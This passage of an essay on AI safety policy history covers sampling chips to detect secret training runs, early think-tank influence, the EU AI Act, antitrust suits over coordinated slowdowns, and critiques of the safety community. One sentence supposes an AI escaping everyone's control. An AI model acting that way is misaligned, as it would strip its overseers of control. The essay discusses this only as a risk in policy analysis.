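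Checking how somebody is using a large number of chips is also partly an engineering problem. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep a full record of each training run, and inspectors would compare it with the snapshots from a random sample of chips. If 1% of a country's chips are used for a secret run, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. The sample can stay almost the same size however many chips there are.

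Inspecting a random sample of chips is much cheaper than inspecting them all, but inspectors can draw one only if they know where all the chips are. A government also has to let them in and accept the result. An engineer who works on this method is not a technical solutionist, because the method is useless without a political agreement.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, though many researchers think mainly of catastrophes from future systems or treat safety as a branch of engineering. On their definition, an inspection law and a new training method are both safety work, and a funder should judge each by how much harm it is likely to prevent. That would make the division between technical and governance work less important than it appears from the budgets. The division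 would still matter if nobody had the skills to turn a test into an enforceable rule.

### What an earlier start might have gained

The best evidence that early policy work can influence government comes from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its founder, Jason Matheny, and one of its chip specialists, Saif Khan, moved to the White House. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The government had its own military reasons for this, so the centre was not solely responsible. But within three years of opening, it had supplied people and research that officials wanted. We can only guess whether officials would have been as interested in a similar centre founded in 2012.

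Europe's experience is another reason to think that starting early helps. The 2021 draft of the AI Act was badly suited to general-purpose models, but legislators already had a bill they could amend when ChatGPT appeared. The United States had no such bill, and Congress was still discussing drafts in 2026. The two political systems differ in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best, but it does weaken the argument that early rules are useless if they are written for the wrong AI systems.

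Competition law is a more specific gap. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a suit accusing four companies of illegally coordinating to slow AI down. In November nonprofits sued five companies for the opposite reason, asking a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A company that wants to slow down with its rivals therefore has to worry about both kinds of suit. People who had expected a race since the 1990s could have foreseen this problem and drafted an exemption. Few had analysed it besides the legal scholars Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, who did so in 2021.

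The groups in the November suit also show which alliances were available. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) names Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, among the plaintiffs. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may need a broader base to achieve its aims. These groups have members and lobbying experience, which the safety community lacked. It is unclear how many of them would have cared about superintelligence in 2014, when there were no chatbots for them to object to.

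### What the social scientists found

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the social scientists Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) make a somewhat different charge. They examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, and argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety had become one community, in which recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university group, take a job at an AI company on the advice of the same network, and then use the network's forums to decide what to work on.

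Ahmed and colleagues' account helps explain how the belief that engineering came first could persist, since the people who taught newcomers also funded them and judged their work. But they studied how the community forms and spreads its ideas, so their account cannot show that outsiders would have chosen better policies. It also complicates the claim that the field had too little political influence. Ahmed and colleagues worried that the field's members had spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, and that policy-makers in Europe and America were turning to those members for solutions.

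In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) wrote that the technical agenda was "inadequate to address critical questions" and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit AI's dangers. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying a system together with the people and institutions around it. A perfectly obedient AI can still do great harm if a bank uses it to refuse loans unfairly or a police force uses it to watch dissidents, and aligning it more closely with its owner would not help the victims.

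This is a sound argument against solutionism, and MIRI now makes a similar one about who would control an aligned superintelligence. But it does not show that sociotechnical research can replace alignment. If an AI escapes everyone's control, better rules about who may use it will not restore that control. In November 2023, Lazar helped to organise a meeting between safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability and transparency, which Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes. Nothing in either group's research would have prevented such a meeting ten years earlier.

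Some critics would not have welcomed an earlier turn to governance. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) objected to how firmly Vice President Kamala Harris had anchored policy to "safe AI" in a speech that year. Harris had included present harms to individuals and communities, but Chen saw the frame itself as a problem. If a safety lobby had reached Washington in 2013 with no knowledge of civil rights or labour law, it might have turned such critics into opponents sooner.

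### Reasons for waiting

Before ChatGPT, there was a small audience for some AI policy questions, and probably none for a halt. Brad Sherman had been asking for help since 2003, and the Georgetown centre found officials who wanted to talk about chips. Defenders of the delay can say that almost nobody would have listened, and the White House did set the long-term concerns aside in 2016. Most academics also dismissed the field until quite recently. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that they saw it as "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. ChatGPT changed this by letting everyone try the technology.

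Early rules could also have done harm by targeting the wrong systems. Hibbard's happiness clause would have imposed a dangerous design on every licensed project, and even in 2021 the European Commission overlooked general-purpose models. That risk was a good reason not to pass a detailed law in 2005, but a weaker reason not to study licensing, inspection powers or liability, because none of these depends much on how an AI works.

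A partisan backlash is also a real danger. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes the investor Mike Solana, who called it "totally absurd" to confuse existential risk with the diversity of generated images. An early alliance with the critics of biased AI might have led Republicans to treat the whole subject as left-wing. Trump did revoke his predecessor's AI order, and Leading the Future began with around $100 million. But the 99 to 1 Senate vote, the bipartisan shutdown bill, and the statement signed by both Bannon and Rice are evidence against a partisan split. So far the issue has caused more division within each party than between them, and nobody can know whether an earlier campaign would have kept it that way.

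The strongest defence of the field's technical focus is that governments now use its results. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans of a kind that companies and outside evaluators worked out in 2023, and the European code calls for evaluations that hardly existed before 2022. Without this work, legislators might have had little concrete to require. But most of the useful work came from researchers who tested real models after 2020. MIRI's earlier work on ideal agents and self-trusting proofs, which took up the field's attention while policy was neglected, has contributed almost nothing to these rules.

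Researchers could also have done both. Three policy specialists at $100,000 a year each would have cost $3 million over a decade, about a sixth of what *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records for governance in 2023 alone. They could have drafted a licensing law and an antitrust exemption without speaking publicly about superintelligence. Having those drafts ready would have been cheap insurance even for someone who thought the public was unlikely to become alarmed. The drafts might still have changed little, since SB 1047 was a finished bill backed by a safety group, and a governor's veto stopped it.
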